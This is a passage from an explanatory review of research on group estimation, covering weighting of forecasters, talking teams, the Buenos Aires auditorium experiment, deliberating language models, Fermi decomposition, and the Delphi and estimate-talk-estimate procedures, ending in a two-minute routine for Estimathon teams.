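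(s₂² − r·s₁·s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

and the second person gets the rest. Suppose both typical errors are really 10 and r is 0.8. Equal weights are then best, and the expected squared error is 90, compared with 100 for one person alone. But suppose that, by chance, their past guesses suggest typical errors of 9 and 11. The formula gives the first person 96 per cent of the weight, which raises the expected squared error to 98 and wastes most of the benefit of having two people. If the record suggests 8.5 and 11.5, the weights are 112 per cent and −12 per cent.

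If the difference between 9 and 11 were real, the same weights would reduce the expected squared error from 90 to 81. The possible gain is therefore about as large as the possible loss, and it is impossible to tell from a short record which to expect. After 20 questions, two equally good people with normally distributed errors would appear to differ by at least this much about one time in six. Weighting is riskiest when people are similarly accurate and make similar errors. If r were zero, the mistaken weights would be 60 and 40 per cent, and the expected squared error would rise only from 50 to 52.

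In *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, Huang, Broomell and Golman designed a statistical test for whether a record of past forecasts is long enough to justify abandoning equal weights. They applied it to eight or nine economists from the European Central Bank's survey, leaving out the crisis years 2008 and 2009. For inflation, the calculated weights needed about 32 past forecasts per person, and contribution weights needed fewer. For unemployment, the calculated weights needed about 48 and contribution weights about 40. These figures apply to experts who forecast the same quantity repeatedly, so a group that faces a new subject each time may need more.

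Giving equal weight to the guesses of a few good people is less risky than calculating exact weights, because it only requires finding some of the better guessers. It can still go wrong when there are few past results to judge them by, as it did for the students who relied on two economists. An Estimathon team sees at most 13 results, on unrelated subjects, which is too few for either approach. A team that wants to weight its members would do better to have them privately write down guesses for several dozen practice questions of each kind, then check whether the same people keep coming closest.

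## Does a team that talks beat the average of its members?

A team that talks usually makes better estimates than its average member. It has more trouble beating the average of its members' guesses, which anyone could calculate without a meeting, and it rarely beats its best member. Discussion also makes members' own guesses more accurate, so a team's advantage can look larger when its estimate is compared with the guesses they made beforehand than with those they would make afterwards.

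Suppose three people guess the distance between two cities that are 1,000 km apart. They first write down 700, 1,050 and 1,700 km, which average 1,150 km. Then someone mentions that Germany is about 900 km long from north to south, and they privately revise their guesses to 850, 1,050 and 1,200 km, which average about 1,033 km. Finally, they agree on 1,080 km. In this invented example, the team beats the average of its members' first guesses but not the average of their revised ones.

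| Benchmark | Estimate (km) | Miss (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Average member, before talking | – | 350 |
| Average of the first guesses | 1,150 | 150 |
| Best member | 1,050 | 50 |
| Average of the revised guesses | 1,033 | 33 |
| **Team estimate** | 1,080 | 80 |

The team beat its average member and the average of the first guesses. Averaging the revised guesses would have been even more accurate, so the gain here came from discussion rather than from agreeing on an answer.

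Older reviews mostly used the easier benchmarks. Collins, in *Group deliberation*, reports that Hill's 1982 review of fifty years of research found groups typically about as accurate as their second-best member, and that Gigone and Hastie (1997) found groups more accurate than the typical individual judgment. Simply averaging the members' guesses, without any discussion, might also match the second-best member. If five people make independent, unbiased errors that follow a normal distribution, the average of their guesses misses by about a fifth less than the second-closest guess. Real errors seldom meet all these conditions, which leaves some room for discussion to help.

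A few studies report better results for teams. Stern, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *How Much Group is Necessary?*, cite work by Laughlin, Gonzalez and Sommer (2003) as evidence that groups can estimate as well as their most accurate member. *Collective Estimation* compared 60 people working alone with 60 groups of six, some of whom received reference values. Stern and colleagues count it among the studies in which groups beat individuals, but six people should beat one even if they only average their guesses.

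### Do teams weigh opinions well, or do their members learn?

Researchers used to attribute good team estimates to teams giving more weight to their more competent members. In *Why groups perform better than individuals at quantitative judgment tasks*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2012) proposed that the members themselves become more accurate while they work together, which psychologists call group-to-individual transfer. A team could then do well even if it simply averaged their improved guesses.

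To tell the two explanations apart, Schultze and colleagues had people alternate between private guesses and team estimates of the distances between European capitals. The private guesses became much more accurate after the first discussion, and the team estimates were no more accurate than the average of their members' improved guesses. Feedback about expertise made the members improve even more.

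Stern and colleagues repeated the experiment with 183 students and added a control group that never talked. Everyone first estimated ten distances alone. Some then formed teams of three, wrote down a private guess for each of ten more distances, and discussed every one. Other teams discussed only the first of the ten and then split up. The control group kept working alone. A second experiment, with 252 students, used the same design but asked them to estimate the weights of objects in the room, such as a hammer or an umbrella, without lifting them.

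The table shows how far private guesses missed, as a percentage of the true value.

| Task and team | Before any discussion | First question after it | Remaining eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances, discussed every time | 49% | 26% | 30% |
| Distances, discussed once | 48% | 30% | 32% |
| Weights, discussed every time | 237% | 148% | 150% |
| Weights, discussed once | 229% | 180% | 180% |

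Nearly all of the improvement came from the first discussion, and it lasted after the team split up. People who worked alone throughout improved by less than two percentage points on either task.

The weaker members improved most. In the teams that discussed every distance, the least accurate member's error fell by 47 points and the middle member's by 11, while the best member's hardly changed. On the weights, the least accurate member improved by 207 points, but the best member seems to have got worse, by 29 points in teams that kept talking and 59 in teams that talked once. Part of this is luck, because someone who comes last of three on ten questions has probably been unlucky as well as unskilled. On the weights, the least accurate people who worked alone improved too, by 46 points.

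Members learned roughly how large the answers should be, but they didn't get better at ranking them, for example at telling which of two distances was longer. Stern and colleagues think people picked up reference values from one another, and cite an earlier experiment on car prices in which people could discuss anything except numbers and did not improve.

The results for the teams' own estimates differed by task. For distances, teams missed by 26 per cent and averages of three people who had never talked missed by 32 per cent, a gap that could have been chance. On the nine questions after the first discussion, teams missed by 25 per cent, while the average of the guesses their members had just written down missed by 23 per cent. So agreeing on an answer did not improve accuracy, as Schultze and colleagues had found.

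When estimating weights, teams missed by 142 per cent, while averages of guesses by people who had never talked missed by 220 per cent. Teams also did better than the average of their members' latest guesses, missing by 134 per cent compared with 144 per cent. This second gain is small and the errors are very large, but it is some evidence that teams can weigh opinions well.

Stern and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from bracketing, which is when a team's guesses fall on both sides of the truth. If three people's errors are independent and unbiased, this should happen 75 per cent of the time. It happened for 63 per cent of the distances but only 33 per cent of the weights, because most people guessed far too high on the weights. When all three guesses are too high, the lowest is always the closest, and a team that leans towards it will beat the average. The explanation is plausible,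 but it rests on a comparison of two tasks that also differed in other ways, and only 28 teams discussed every weight.

When people estimated distances, one discussion followed by separate guesses worked about as well as discussing every question. The averages of people who had talked once were off by 25 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for teams that kept meeting. Talking only once would save a lot of time on a long list of similar questions. But Estimathon problems have little in common. Knowing the length of Germany, for example, doesn't help a team estimate how many 747s Boeing has built.

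### When does talking help a pair?

*The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* compared discussion with averaging in pairs and found that the result depended on the kind of question. If the answer could lie anywhere in a wide range, discussion beat averaging because it helped people avoid or drop terrible guesses. If the range had natural limits, pairs who guessed first and then talked did about as well as the average of their two guesses.

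Stern and colleagues give an example that shows why. A person who thinks New York City has 200 million inhabitants can be talked out of it in one sentence, because the whole United States has only about 320 million. If the other person guessed 8 million, averaging would give 104 million, while discussion would probably end near 8 million. Arguing about whether the city has 6 or 7 million people is much harder, but getting it right would also improve the estimate much less. With percentages, no guess can be off by more than 100 points, so a single bad one does less damage to an average.

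Pairs who talked without first guessing separately did much worse on both kinds of question, because they considered a narrower range of answers. The first number mentioned may anchor the rest of the discussion, and the pair can't reject a bad guess by comparing it with a good one if neither person has made one.

In *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015), people first guessed separately at quantities such as the height of the tallest building and the percentage of American deaths caused by heart attacks. Some of them then discussed the questions online, and their second private guesses were more accurate and closer together. Barbara Mellers and Ike Silver, who study why discussion makes some groups more accurate and others merely more confident, told Knowledge at Wharton that the best teams consist of people who are aware of how much they know.

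### An auditorium of 5,180 people

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes the largest experiment on talking teams, which took place at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires in September 2015. Mariano Sigman, one of the researchers, read out eight questions from the stage, including one about the height of the Eiffel Tower. The 5,180 people in the audience had 20 seconds to write down an answer to each and rate their confidence from 0 to 10.

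They then found the others in their group, who were sitting next to them. Each group had five players and a moderator, who recorded the answer but took no part in the discussion. The groups discussed four of the eight questions, with one minute to agree on each answer, and the moderator wrote an X if the group couldn't agree. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again on their own.

The main results come from the 280 groups, with 1,400 players, that handed in complete answers. To combine questions with answers of very different sizes, the researchers divided each guess's distance from the median guess by the typical distance from that median. They dropped guesses that were more than 15 times the typical distance from the median.

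| Team estimates averaged | Compared with the average first guess of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 people | No clear difference |
| 2 | 10 people | No clear difference |
| 3 | 15 people | Teams more accurate |
| 4 | 20 people | Teams more accurate |
| 4 | All 1,400 people | Teams more accurate, with 49% less error |

The first row is the one that matters to a single team, though the experiment is famous for the result in the last row. A minute of talk did not make one team detectably more accurate than the average of the guesses its members had already written down.

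Four teams can beat 1,400 people even though one team cannot beat five, because averaging several teams removes much of the extra spread that discussion creates between them and keeps the benefit of their smaller bias. Navajas and colleagues found that the team estimates were less biased than the averages of the members' first guesses. Discussion also moved people within a group closer together, but the group averages of the revised guesses were more spread out than those of the first guesses.

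Suppose the average of five first guesses has a bias of 10 and a typical variation of 5, while a team's estimate has a bias of 5 and a typical variation of 10. If we average the estimates from m independent groups, the typical miss is the square root of bias² + variation²/m.

| Groups averaged | Typical miss using first guesses | Typical miss using team estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
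| 4 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| 280 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

With one group, the team's estimate and the average of its members' first guesses are equally good. Averaging more first guesses barely helps, because nearly all of their error is bias. The average of four team estimates is more accurate than the average of all 1,400 people's first guesses.

The same reasoning explains why, after the discussion, combining revised guesses from people in different groups gave 26 per cent less error on average than combining revised guesses from people who had talked to each other. The discussion had made guesses within each group more alike. Five revised guesses from five different groups were more accurate than the average of every first guess in the auditorium.

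The players' improvement probably didn't come just from having more time to think. On the four questions that the groups didn't discuss, the error of the average fell by less than 3 per cent on the second attempt. This also suggests that people hadn't learned a general skill of estimation from the discussion. On the discussed questions, individual errors fell by 31 per cent.

Navajas and colleagues then checked whether the groups might simply have applied a rule to their first guesses. They calculated what each group would have answered under seven rules:

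- the mean
- the median
- a "soft median", which gives half the weight to the middle guess and a quarter to each of its neighbours
- a mean that leaves out guesses several orders of magnitude from the rest
- the guess of the most confident member
- a mean weighted by confidence
- a mean that gives more weight to members who later changed their guesses least

The actual team estimates were more accurate than those from any of the seven rules. Two of the rules had an adjustable setting, and the researchers used whichever value worked best, which made those rules harder to beat.

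However, all seven rules start from the first guesses, so none of them tests the explanation Schultze and colleagues proposed, that members improve and the team roughly averages their new opinions. The auditorium results are compatible with that explanation. Averages of revised guesses were more accurate overall than averages of team estimates, although this varied by question. But people wrote their revised guesses after hearing their team's answer, so these results don't clearly test the explanation either. In a repeat with 100 students, participants said they had mostly reasoned together rather than averaged.

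That repeat is also the best evidence that the main finding was not a fluke of one evening. The average of four team estimates from the laboratory beat the average of all 5,180 first guesses from the auditorium. But both experiments used the same four discussed questions, a small sample of what people might estimate. Many of the paper's tests also treat 1,000 random draws from the same 280 groups as new evidence, so their tiny p-values mean little. And the teams were compared with the mean of the 1,400 first guesses, which may not be the most accurate way to combine lopsided guesses.

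### Discussion in larger groups

Conversation works better in groups of five than in groups of a hundred. Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, tested discussion in large groups at science fairs in 11 French towns. The 1,958 participants formed 33 groups, with an average of almost 60 members. Participants sat in a grid and answered one problem five times in silence over several minutes. Then they could talk to their immediate neighbours, up to eight people, and wrote down an answer every minute for ten more minutes.

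Only ten of the groups estimated a factual quantity. The others worked on logic, arithmetic or ethical problems.

| | Lifts in the Empire State Building | Goals in the 2010 World Cup |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 73 | 145 |
| Groups | 6 | 4 |
| Average person's miss before talking | 55 | 96 |
| Average person's miss after talking | 48 | 52 |
| Groups whose mean became more accurate | 6 | 2 |

Individual guesses improved far more on the football question, but the group averages did not improve overall, since two got better and two got worse. The diversity prediction theorem implies that people can become more accurate by moving closer together while their mean stays the same, which is roughly what happened with the goals. On the lifts question, nearly everyone had guessed too low, and discussion raised the whole group's guesses without reducing their spread, so the mean improved as well.

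Mercier and Claidière argue that people followed good arguments rather than drifting towards the group's earlier average. In nine of the ten groups, members moved more towards the true answer than towards that average. Ten groups and two questions are too few to establish how often discussion will improve a large crowd's average, but the results are evidence against the fear that discussion generally ruins it.

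Discussion had a much larger effect on the logic and arithmetic problems. In one, a version of a well-known puzzle, a baguette and a sweet cost €1.10 together, and the baguette costs €1 more than the sweet. The sweet costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. The majority was right in 2 of 13 groups before discussion and in all 13 afterwards. On the harder of the two problems, the share of correct answers rose from 12 to 84 per cent.

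A person who has the right answer to such a problem can prove it to the others, so the group does as well as its best member. But nobody can prove from memory that the Empire State Building has 73 lifts. Estimathon includes both kinds of question, so a team will probably find it easier to match its best mathematician on the number of primes with distinct digits than its best guesser on the weight of the Eiffel Tower.

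### Forecasting teams and language models

Some of the research that people cite in favour of teams concerns forecasts rather than quantities. Mercier and Claidière mention a 2014 paper by Barbara Mellers and colleagues on a geopolitical forecasting tournament, in which discussion improved predictions, including among larger groups on an internet forum. The forecasters judged the probabilities of events, which must lie between 0 and 100 per cent. Their teams therefore had no chance to correct an answer that was wrong by a factor of a thousand, and their success doesn't show how well a team would estimate a number with no upper limit.

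In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), some of the researchers behind the auditorium experiment tried a similar procedure on language models. They used three small, cheap models: Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5-nano from OpenAI and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from Google. Each model first answered alone. Then one instance of each joined a simulated chat room, where they exchanged messages of about seven words for up to ten rounds and tried to agree.

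In the first task, participants estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar from a photograph that also showed a one-euro coin for scale. There were 14 photographs, and the jars held between 38 and 589 disks. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues scored the answers by squared log error, which the last column shows as a typical factor of error.

| Answer | Squared log error | Typically wrong by a factor of |
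|---|---|---|
| One model, before discussion | 0.230 | 3.0 |
| Average of the three models' first answers | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Team estimate | 0.164 | 2.5 |
| One model, after discussion | 0.159 | 2.5 |

The teams of models beat the average of their members' first answers, which single human teams in Buenos Aires had not clearly done. Showing the models one another's numbers without letting them talk also helped, but less. As with people, much of the benefit remained when the models answered alone again. The gain was modest, and the teams were still poor at the task. For a jar of 300 disks, being wrong by a factor of 2.5 means answering 120 or 750.

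Unlike people, models can be copied, so the researchers also formed teams of three identical members. Whichever model they used, these teams did no better than the average of the three copies' separate answers. Copies can give different answers, but they probably make similar mistakes for similar reasons, so they can correct little in one another's answers.

The models also forecast the winners of the 12 groups and 32 knockout matches at the 2026 football World Cup. They gave probabilities without access to news or search, and their training data ended before the tournament draw. The average of four teams' forecasts was more accurate than the average of 12 separate forecasts in 31 of the 44 cases. The four-team average was also about as accurate as the prices on Polymarket, a betting market whose users knew about current injuries and form. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues did not test teams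 of copies on these forecasts.

The mixed teams were less accurate than their best member, Google's model, both at counting disks and at forecasting football. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues reply that nobody could have known beforehand which model would do best, so a mixed team is the safer choice. That is a fair defence for the football forecasts, which were made before the World Cup began. For the disks, a few practice photographs with known answers would probably have been enough to identify the best model.

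## How should a team discuss a question?

A team can reason its way to a number, rather than average its members' guesses, by splitting the number into parts, roughly guessing each part and combining the guesses. Many people call this kind of decomposition Fermi estimation, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. As Stafford recounts in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Fermi estimated the power of the first American nuclear test from how far the shockwave carried a piece of paper he had dropped.

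In their experiments, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues asked groups of people how many steps are in the staircase inside the Obelisk of Buenos Aires. One group of four thought the monument was about 70 m tall, like a building with 20 floors. At 10 steps per floor, that made 200 steps. Someone suggested that 15 steps per floor was more likely, which made 300. Someone else thought 300 was too many, and the group settled on 250.

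The true answer is 206, so their first calculation was nearly right and the correction made it worse. Another group mostly compared guesses. Its members mentioned 75, 100, 300 and 400, and they also settled on 250. The median of those four numbers is 200, so this group would have been more accurate if it had taken the median without discussion. These two conversations show that decomposition can go wrong and that discussion can move a group away from a good average, but one question can't show which method is better.

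### How errors in the parts combine

When a team multiplies its guesses for the parts of a question, the log errors of those guesses add up to the log error of the answer. Suppose a theatre has 40 rows of 50 seats, or 2,000 seats. A team that guesses 50 rows of 40 seats also gets 2,000. Its log errors, in base ten, are +0.10 for the rows and −0.10 for the seats per row, which cancel. A team that guesses 50 rows of 60 seats gets 3,000. Its log errors are +0.10 and +0.08, which add up to +0.18, so its answer is 1.5 times the true number.

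More generally, suppose an answer is the product of k parts. If the guesses for the parts are unbiased on the log scale, each has a typical log error of s, and the errors in any two parts have a correlation of r, then the typical log error of the answer is

s × √(k[1 + (k − 1)r])

The table shows the typical error of the answer when each part is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5.

| Parts | Independent errors (r = 0) | Partly shared errors (r = 0.5) | Fully shared errors (r = 1) |
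|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 7.6 |

Independent errors partly cancel, so combining three parts gives an answer that is typically wrong by a factor of 2.0 instead of 3.4. That is still a larger error than in any one part. Decomposition therefore helps only if people know the parts much better than the whole. In this example, using three independent parts helps if a direct guess would typically be wrong by more than a factor of two.

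A shared error compounds when the parts are multiplied. As MacGregor and Armstrong point out in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), two parts that are each 20 per cent too high make the answer 44 per cent too high. The error can cancel when one part is divided by another, so someone who overestimates every length by 20 per cent can still divide the height of a tower by the height of a floor and get the right number of floors.

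The formula can also be wrong, even if every estimate in it is right. The group that discussed the Obelisk assumed that its staircase was like one in an ordinary building, and estimating the number of floors more carefully would not have corrected that assumption.

### When decomposition helps people working alone

MacGregor and Armstrong tested decomposition on 280 people who answered an advertisement in a student newspaper. The study covered ten quantities. Some people guessed four or six of them directly, while others guessed the parts of two or three, following steps the researchers had written. The table shows the factor by which each group was wrong on average. All the quantities except wheat are for the United States.

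| Quantity | True value | Direct guess wrong by a factor of | Decomposed guess wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area (square miles) | 3,540,940 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
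| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.7 | 6.9 |

MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that decomposition helps people estimate numbers of seven or more digits that they are very unsure about, but can make other estimates worse. In their reanalysis of a 1988 study, decomposition cut the typical error on six large and uncertain quantities from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3, but raised it from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 on five smaller quantities that people roughly agreed about. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon had earlier tested the method with 151 people in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, and the results suggested that it helped most when people knew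 little about the subject.

The seven-digit rule is only a rough guide. Among the six large quantities in the table, only the estimates for the area, the car accidents and the wheat improved by clearly more than chance. Among the four small ones, the estimate for the coin improved and the estimate for Argentine immigrants got much worse, while the other two differences could have been due to chance.

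How well people know the parts seems to matter more than the number of digits in the answer. The calculation for Argentine immigrants included the population of the United States, and the median guess for that was wrong by a factor of almost two. The parts were no easier to guess than the number of immigrants, and the errors in those guesses were not independent. *TV Guide* was the only large quantity for which the estimates got worse, and the researchers blame poor guesses for the parts there too.

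Decomposition also did more to prevent enormous errors than to produce close answers. Over the ten problems, 9.0 per cent of the decomposed guesses came within 10 per cent of the truth, compared with 10.9 per cent of the direct ones. Decomposition is therefore very useful to a team that thinks a number could be anywhere between a thousand and a billion, but it offers little to a team that already knows the number to within 20 per cent.

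Researchers, like other people, have a poor feel for large numbers. MacGregor and Armstrong admit that the earlier paper by Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon printed 66.5 billion, instead of 66.5 million, as the number of cards that listeners sent to a Philadelphia radio station. Other papers repeated the figure, and nobody questioned it.

### Does decomposing together help?

If every member of a team uses the same formula, taking the geometric mean of their guesses for each part and multiplying those means gives exactly the geometric mean of their separate answers. Working through the parts together can therefore help only if the discussion changes something, for example by producing a better formula or letting the team rely on whoever knows most about each part.

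Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested this in three studies with 900 people in Argentina. In the first, 500 people answered eight questions alone. They then formed 125 groups of four and discussed four of the questions in an online chatroom, with five minutes for each, then answered all eight alone again. As in the auditorium, one unit of error was the typical distance from the median guess, but here the researchers discarded guesses more than 2.5 units from the median.

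In the chat groups, the average of a group's first guesses missed by 1.18 units, and the team estimate missed by 0.72, which is 39 per cent less. Single teams in the auditorium had shown no such clear advantage, perhaps because they had one minute instead of five.

Ten trained raters read the conversations and scored each from 0 to 10 on how far the group had combined its members' guesses, and again on how far it had decomposed the problem. Groups that did a lot of one did little of the other. Groups that decomposed more had smaller errors, but the correlation was only −0.20, so the ratings accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in error. Five language models that received only a definition of decomposition gave similar ratings, and their higher ratings also predicted smaller errors in all three studies.

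Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues rule out some simpler explanations. The groups that mostly decomposed did not start with better guesses. They talked for longer, but groups that talked longer were not generally more accurate. The most accurate and most confident members didn't dominate, since all four members contributed about equally. But the groups chose how to talk, and those that happened to know something useful about the parts may have found decomposing easier.

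The second study removed that choice by showing sixty new groups a short video before their discussions. Half of the groups were taught to pool their first guesses, sharing them and combining them however they liked. The other half were taught to decompose the problem into smaller ones. The decomposing groups were more accurate, by 0.26 standard deviations (p = 0.04). If errors were normally distributed, a decomposing group would beat a pooling group about 57 per cent of the time. The decomposing groups' estimates were better than 73 per cent of their members' first guesses, compared with 63 per cent for the pooling groups.

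The paper has since appeared in *Nature Communications*. ScienceAlert, a news site, reported that the decomposing groups "consistently produced more accurate answers", which is too strong. Stafford, who admires the research, points out that 30 groups in each condition are too few for a well-powered study. A difference this small between two sets of 30 results would usually give a p-value nearer 0.3, so the statistical test seems to have treated a group's answers to different questions as separate results.

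Another check makes the result look fragile. The researchers excluded conversations that reached the exact answer, in case someone had looked it up. They report z = 1.95 and p = 0.04, but that z corresponds to a two-sided p of 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

The study also had no groups that discussed the questions without instructions, so it is unclear whether decomposing the questions helped groups or being told to pool numbers hurt them. Either way, a team would do better to decompose a question than to negotiate over its first guesses.

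In the third study, all 160 participants learned to decompose questions. Half then worked in groups of four, and half worked alone, typing their reasoning into an empty chatroom. Both improved on the questions they worked through, but people in groups improved much more, reducing their errors by 0.58 standard deviations more than people working alone.

One possible reason is that group members correct one another. Groups used expressions such as "too much", "too little" and "better" more often than people working alone did in their notes, and people whose conversations contained more of these expressions made more accurate final guesses. But a correction can also replace a good number with a worse one, as happened in the Obelisk group.

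Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues conclude that decomposition works better in groups, but the third study doesn't fully establish this. People in groups also heard three other people's numbers, which helps whether or not anyone decomposes. To separate the two effects, the study would have needed groups and individuals who did not decompose. The reported tests also compare people's final guesses one at a time, so they don't show whether a team of four would guess better by decomposing together or by decomposing separately and averaging their guesses.

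All three studies used the same eight questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Goals at the 2014 World Cup | 171 |
| Steps in the Obelisk | 206 |
| People in South America (millions) | 373 |
| Length of line A of the Buenos Aires underground (metres) | 10,800 |
| Copa Libertadores football finals with an Argentine team, until 2021 | 37 |
| Ice cream an Argentine eats per year (kilograms) | 7 |
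| Episodes of *Friends* | 236 |
| Countries with territory in the southern hemisphere | 48 |

None of these answers has seven digits in the units that the questions used, so under MacGregor and Armstrong's rule none of them should be decomposed. The two sets of results may still be compatible. MacGregor and Armstrong gave people a fixed list of parts, including some that people knew nothing about, whereas the chat groups could choose parts they knew and drop a calculation that looked wrong. But eight questions are too few to tell which kinds a team should decompose. The number of *Friends* episodes splits easily into seasons and episodes per season, but it is hard to see how anyone would decompose the number of countries in the southern hemisphere except by listing them.

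### Guessing before and after the discussion

A team must also decide when its members should write down their own guesses. The best evidence for doing so before anyone speaks comes from *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads*, in which pairs who skipped this step did much worse. Members can also guess privately again after the discussion and take the median of their new guesses, so they don't have to agree. Psychologists call this sequence estimate-talk-estimate, or the nominal group technique.

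The Delphi method goes further and removes the conversation. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced its central idea at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 1953. It works in rounds:

1. Each person answers a questionnaire alone and anonymously.
2. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, usually the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers.
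3. Everyone answers again, and the organiser may repeat the cycle.
4. The median of the last answers becomes the group's estimate.

The Delphi method is meant to stop the most talkative person from swaying the group and to relieve people of the pressure to conform. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) tested it on groups of 11 to 30 students, mainly from UCLA, with questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. After one round of feedback, the group median was more accurate in 89 cases, less accurate in 51, and unchanged in 80. The gains were small, and people's answers moved closer together much more than they moved towards the truth. A group should therefore not treat agreement reached after seeing its own median as a sign of accuracy.

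If everyone moved to the median, it would stay where it was. It can change only if some people cross from one side of it to the other. Dalkey found that people who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed them, which explains part of the improvement. Thinking again without feedback didn't help. In one experiment, the group's second answers were better on 9 questions and worse on 9, and in another they were better on 4 and worse on 7.

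Dalkey also compared Delphi with conversation. Two groups of five graduate students answered some questions by talking and others by questionnaire. The questionnaire was more accurate on 13 questions and conversation on 7, a difference that could be due to chance. Dalkey had told the talkers to list what they knew, work out the answer in several ways and judge which way was most reliable. These instructions resemble decomposition, and the groups spent about half an hour on each question, yet talking had no clear advantage over exchanging numbers.

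In a second experiment, 23 people saw the group's median and quartiles, guessed again, and then talked in groups of two or three. The feedback improved the overall median on 8 questions and worsened it on 4. The conversations improved it on 9 and worsened it on 8. Dalkey concluded that discussion more often than not makes group estimates worse, but his experiments mostly suggest it made little difference.

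Sending people one another's reasons along with the numbers didn't help either. This is surprising if good arguments make discussion useful, but the reasons were written summaries, and participants couldn't question one another about them.

Later research shows at most a small advantage for Delphi. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, report that a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright counted five studies in which Delphi did better than ordinary discussion and one in which it did worse. Among the studies of numerical estimates, Delphi did better in three, worse in one and equally well in two. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a review published by RAND itself, called the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

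Graefe and Armstrong compared four procedures in a study of 227 students, with 11 groups for each procedure. The students estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans who were 65 or older in 2000, given that it was 4.1 per cent in 1900.

| Procedure | What the group does | Average miss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meeting | Talks and agrees on a number | 7.21 |
| Prediction market | Trades contracts that pay out according to the true answer | 7.07 |
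| Estimate-talk-estimate | Guesses alone, talks, guesses alone again; the median counts | 5.92 |
| Delphi | Guesses alone, reads everyone's anonymous guesses and comments, guesses again; the median counts | 5.62 |

Delphi's average error was 22 per cent smaller than that of ordinary meetings, and estimate-talk-estimate's was 18 per cent smaller, but the differences among the four procedures could have been due to chance. Only Delphi clearly beat the average of its members' first guesses. Because the questions asked for percentages, discussion also had little chance to correct enormous errors. Participants liked estimate-talk-estimate best and rated it highest on seven of eight counts, which matters when a group has to work together for half an hour.

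The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a procedure for collecting experts' estimates that combines elements of both methods. Each expert first researches the question and privately writes down a best guess with a lower and an upper bound. The experts then see one another's anonymous answers and discuss why they differ, but don't have to agree. Each makes a second private estimate, and a coordinator combines these, often by taking their mean. Since the protocol follows the same order as estimate-talk-estimate, the 18 per cent gain over ordinary meetings is a rough guide to what that order might add. That figure doesn't measure the value of the experts' research or of asking for bounds.

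### A procedure for two minutes

An Estimathon team has about 138 seconds for each problem, which is too little for a questionnaire with several rounds but enough for two private guesses and a brief conversation. The first guess needn't take long. When Dalkey varied how long people had to answer almanac questions alone, their errors were smallest at about 30 seconds and slightly larger at one or two minutes. He used only 20 or 30 questions for each time, so the exact best time is uncertain.

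The procedure below is for questions of fact. For a mathematics problem, it makes more sense to let the strongest mathematicians work on a proof while the others move on.

| Time | What the team does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 seconds | Everyone silently writes down a guess | Good: pairs who skipped this step did much worse |
| 30–40 seconds | Everyone shows their number at once | Indirect: seeing the group's median and quartiles improved more answers than it harmed in Dalkey's experiments, but those answers were anonymous |
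| 40–50 seconds | If the guesses are close and someone has a good reason for theirs, the team skips the next step | Indirect: decomposition helped individuals little, or harmed them, on quantities they roughly agreed about |
| 50–100 seconds | Otherwise, one person proposes a formula, whoever knows most about each part supplies a number, and the others challenge it | Moderate: Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found a small advantage over pooling guesses, but their groups had five minutes |
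| 100–110 seconds | The team compares the result with the written guesses and looks for a mistake if they are far apart | Untested, but it would catch a missing zero |
| 110–125 seconds | Everyone writes a second guess, and the team takes the median | Weak: groups that did this had a smaller average miss than ordinary meetings, but possibly by chance |
| 125–138 seconds | The team puts a range around the median and hands in its slip | The right width depends on how sure the team is and on the scoring rule |

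## What happens when people see each other's guesses?

Seeing other people's guesses usually makes each person more accurate, but it can leave the average of all the guesses no better than it was. A simple rule for how people revise their guesses helps to explain this:

new guess = w × own guess + (1 − w) × average of the others' guesses

The weight w is 1 for people who ignore the others and 0 for people who adopt the others' average. Suppose three people guess 100, 200 and 600, and the true number is 350. If each has a w of 0.5, the person who guessed 100 sees that the other two average 400 and moves halfway, to 250. The others move to 275 and 375. The mean of the three guesses is still 300, but the average individual error falls from 217 to 67.

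The mean doesn't change because everyone has the same influence. In a group of n people, each first guess has weight w in its owner's new guess and (1 − w)/(n − 1) in each of the n − 1 others, so its weights add up to 1. If one person doesn't change their guess, it gets more total weight than the others, and the mean moves towards it.

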